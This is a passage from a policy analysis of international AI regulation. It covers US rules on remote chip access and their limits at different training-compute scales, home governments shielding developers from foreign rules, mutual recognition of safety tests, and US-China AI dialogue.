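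The rule's legal basis may be weaker than its commercial effect. The Commerce Department had long advised cloud companies that renting out computing capacity is not in itself an export. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, argued for his bill on remote access, which the House has passed, by saying that existing controls on physical exports don't cover it. A data centre could cite that history in a challenge to the new rule, though an operator that depends on American chips may not want to bring one.

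Control through chips works best on large training runs. With the European Commission's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, the figures are as follows.

| Training compute | Chip-hours | One way to supply them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24, the Toronto company's first model | 1.7 million | 1,000 chips for ten weeks |
| 2 × 10^25, about the largest Chinese runs | 11 million | 5,000 chips for three months |
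| 10^26, the US states' threshold | 56 million | 20,000 chips for four months |

An operator can hardly overlook a customer that rents 20,000 chips for four months, but one that rents 1,000 chips for ten weeks looks much like any other company. A customer that wants to hide can also rent through a subsidiary in a country that isn't on the list. Fine-tuning a published model takes far less computation still.

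The rule also does not affect existing models, chips already in China or Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's. If American chips become harder to rent, Chinese laboratories have more reason to buy from Huawei, and the United States would lose some of its influence over them. How soon this happens depends on how many good chips Chinese factories can make. ChinaTalk still describes China as short of computing power compared with the United States.

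The rule's main weakness for AI safety is that it selects developers by country. A Chinese laboratory that tests its models thoroughly faces the same obstacle as one that tests nothing, while the Toronto company faces none. A government could instead make access to large amounts of computing power depend on the developer's conduct. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report when foreign customers train very capable models. Such a rule could also require the customer to show a safety framework before training begins. It would reach even a developer that only publishes weights, if that developer rents its chips from a company that follows the rule.

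### When the home government takes the developer's side

Home governments often see a foreign rule as an attack on a national industry. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs and other responses to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. In December 2025 his administration barred five Europeans from entering the United States over what it called censorship of Americans. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who oversaw the Digital Services Act. The No Censors on Our Shores Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would make foreign officials inadmissible or deportable for similar conduct.

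The GRANITE Act, a bill proposed in Wyoming, would let people sue foreign governments that try to enforce censorship orders against them. A state cannot allow this on its own, because federal law decides when foreign governments are immune from suit. The federal SPEECH Act of 2010 offers a narrower precedent, since it stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. Congress could pass a similar law for foreign AI fines, but it would change little because American courts already refuse to collect foreign penalties.

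Tariff threats mostly protect the companies that the EU is otherwise best able to regulate. They give the EU a reason not to impose fines that it could easily collect, for example from an American company with large European revenues. A developer that only publishes weights hardly needs this protection, because the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from it anyway.

China has a more formal system. Rules from 2021 let the Commerce Ministry forbid people in China to comply with foreign measures it considers unjustified, and newer regulations address improper extraterritorial jurisdiction more generally. On 19 August 2026, the Justice Ministry applied the newer regulations to the EU, finding that its cross-border inquiries into the retailer JD.com under EU foreign-subsidy rules were improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to the August bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心.

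The case wasn't about AI, but its reasoning could apply to an AI Office request for training records in Hangzhou, which would also be a cross-border inquiry into a Chinese company. A finding against the request would give a reluctant laboratory an official reason to refuse. If the laboratory wanted to answer, perhaps because it sells API access in Spain, it would face conflicting demands from the EU and China. The EU has put its own companies in a similar position since 1996 by forbidding them to comply with certain American sanctions.

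A government that considers banning a Chinese model has to expect that China may retaliate in an unrelated industry. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), by a Japanese centre on trade controls, describes China's response on 5 August 2026 to American restrictions on communications equipment and imports. China tightened controls on exports for American drones, put seven American companies on a retaliation list, suspended routine factory inspections by American certification bodies and opened its first national security investigation under its foreign trade law.

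### Mutual recognition and joint standards

If home governments can control a release and foreign ones usually can't, regulators could divide the work. Under mutual recognition, the AI Office would accept a safety report that a laboratory had already filed with its own government, and that government would do the same for European companies. Each developer would deal only with its home authority, which could compel it to comply.

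Existing laws let one government rely on another's checks or rules in limited cases. The AI Act lets assessment bodies in countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU check high-risk AI systems for the EU market, but it has no equivalent for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting scheme instead of its own. Compute thresholds have also moved closer together without a treaty. The Chinese draft uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the three American states, and the Commerce Ministry says it took account of international practice.

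Governments can share a number much more easily than a judgement, however. A foreign regulator can rely on the home authority's findings only if that authority checks roughly what the regulator would check itself. China's registration form does not cover the same ground, and Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, so a foreign regulator could not assume that the Toronto company's own government would produce a report. The regulator must also trust the home authority to report bad results about a national champion. The EU would have good reason to doubt that China would do this, and China would have good reason to doubt that the United States would.

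Open weights make part of this problem easier. If a Chinese authority certified that a published model could not help someone build a biological weapon, European testers could download the model and repeat the test. They couldn't repeat a check of the training data this way. A reasonable first agreement would therefore cover common tests for dangerous abilities and a common form for reporting incidents, and leave out copyright. China could collect the test results at registration, before the developer uploads the model, when they would be most useful. But a developer might see even this as a new obstacle to publishing, which the ministry has promised to make easy.

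The current test of cooperation is between the United States and China. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American side calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announced arrangements cover consultation and incidents, and neither government has committed to accepting the other's safety tests.

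Chip controls are also partly a bargaining tool with China. This makes them a less dependable safety measure, but it might give the United States something to offer in return for Chinese commitments on testing. The United States issued its rule on remote chip access on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi for the third time that year. The Korea Times reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on sales to Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China.

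The incident channel would have limited use for published weights, because the developer's government would often know no more about a misuse than anyone else. A warning before a very capable model goes online would help other countries more, and China's registration scheme already gives its Commerce Ministry the information it would need to issue one.
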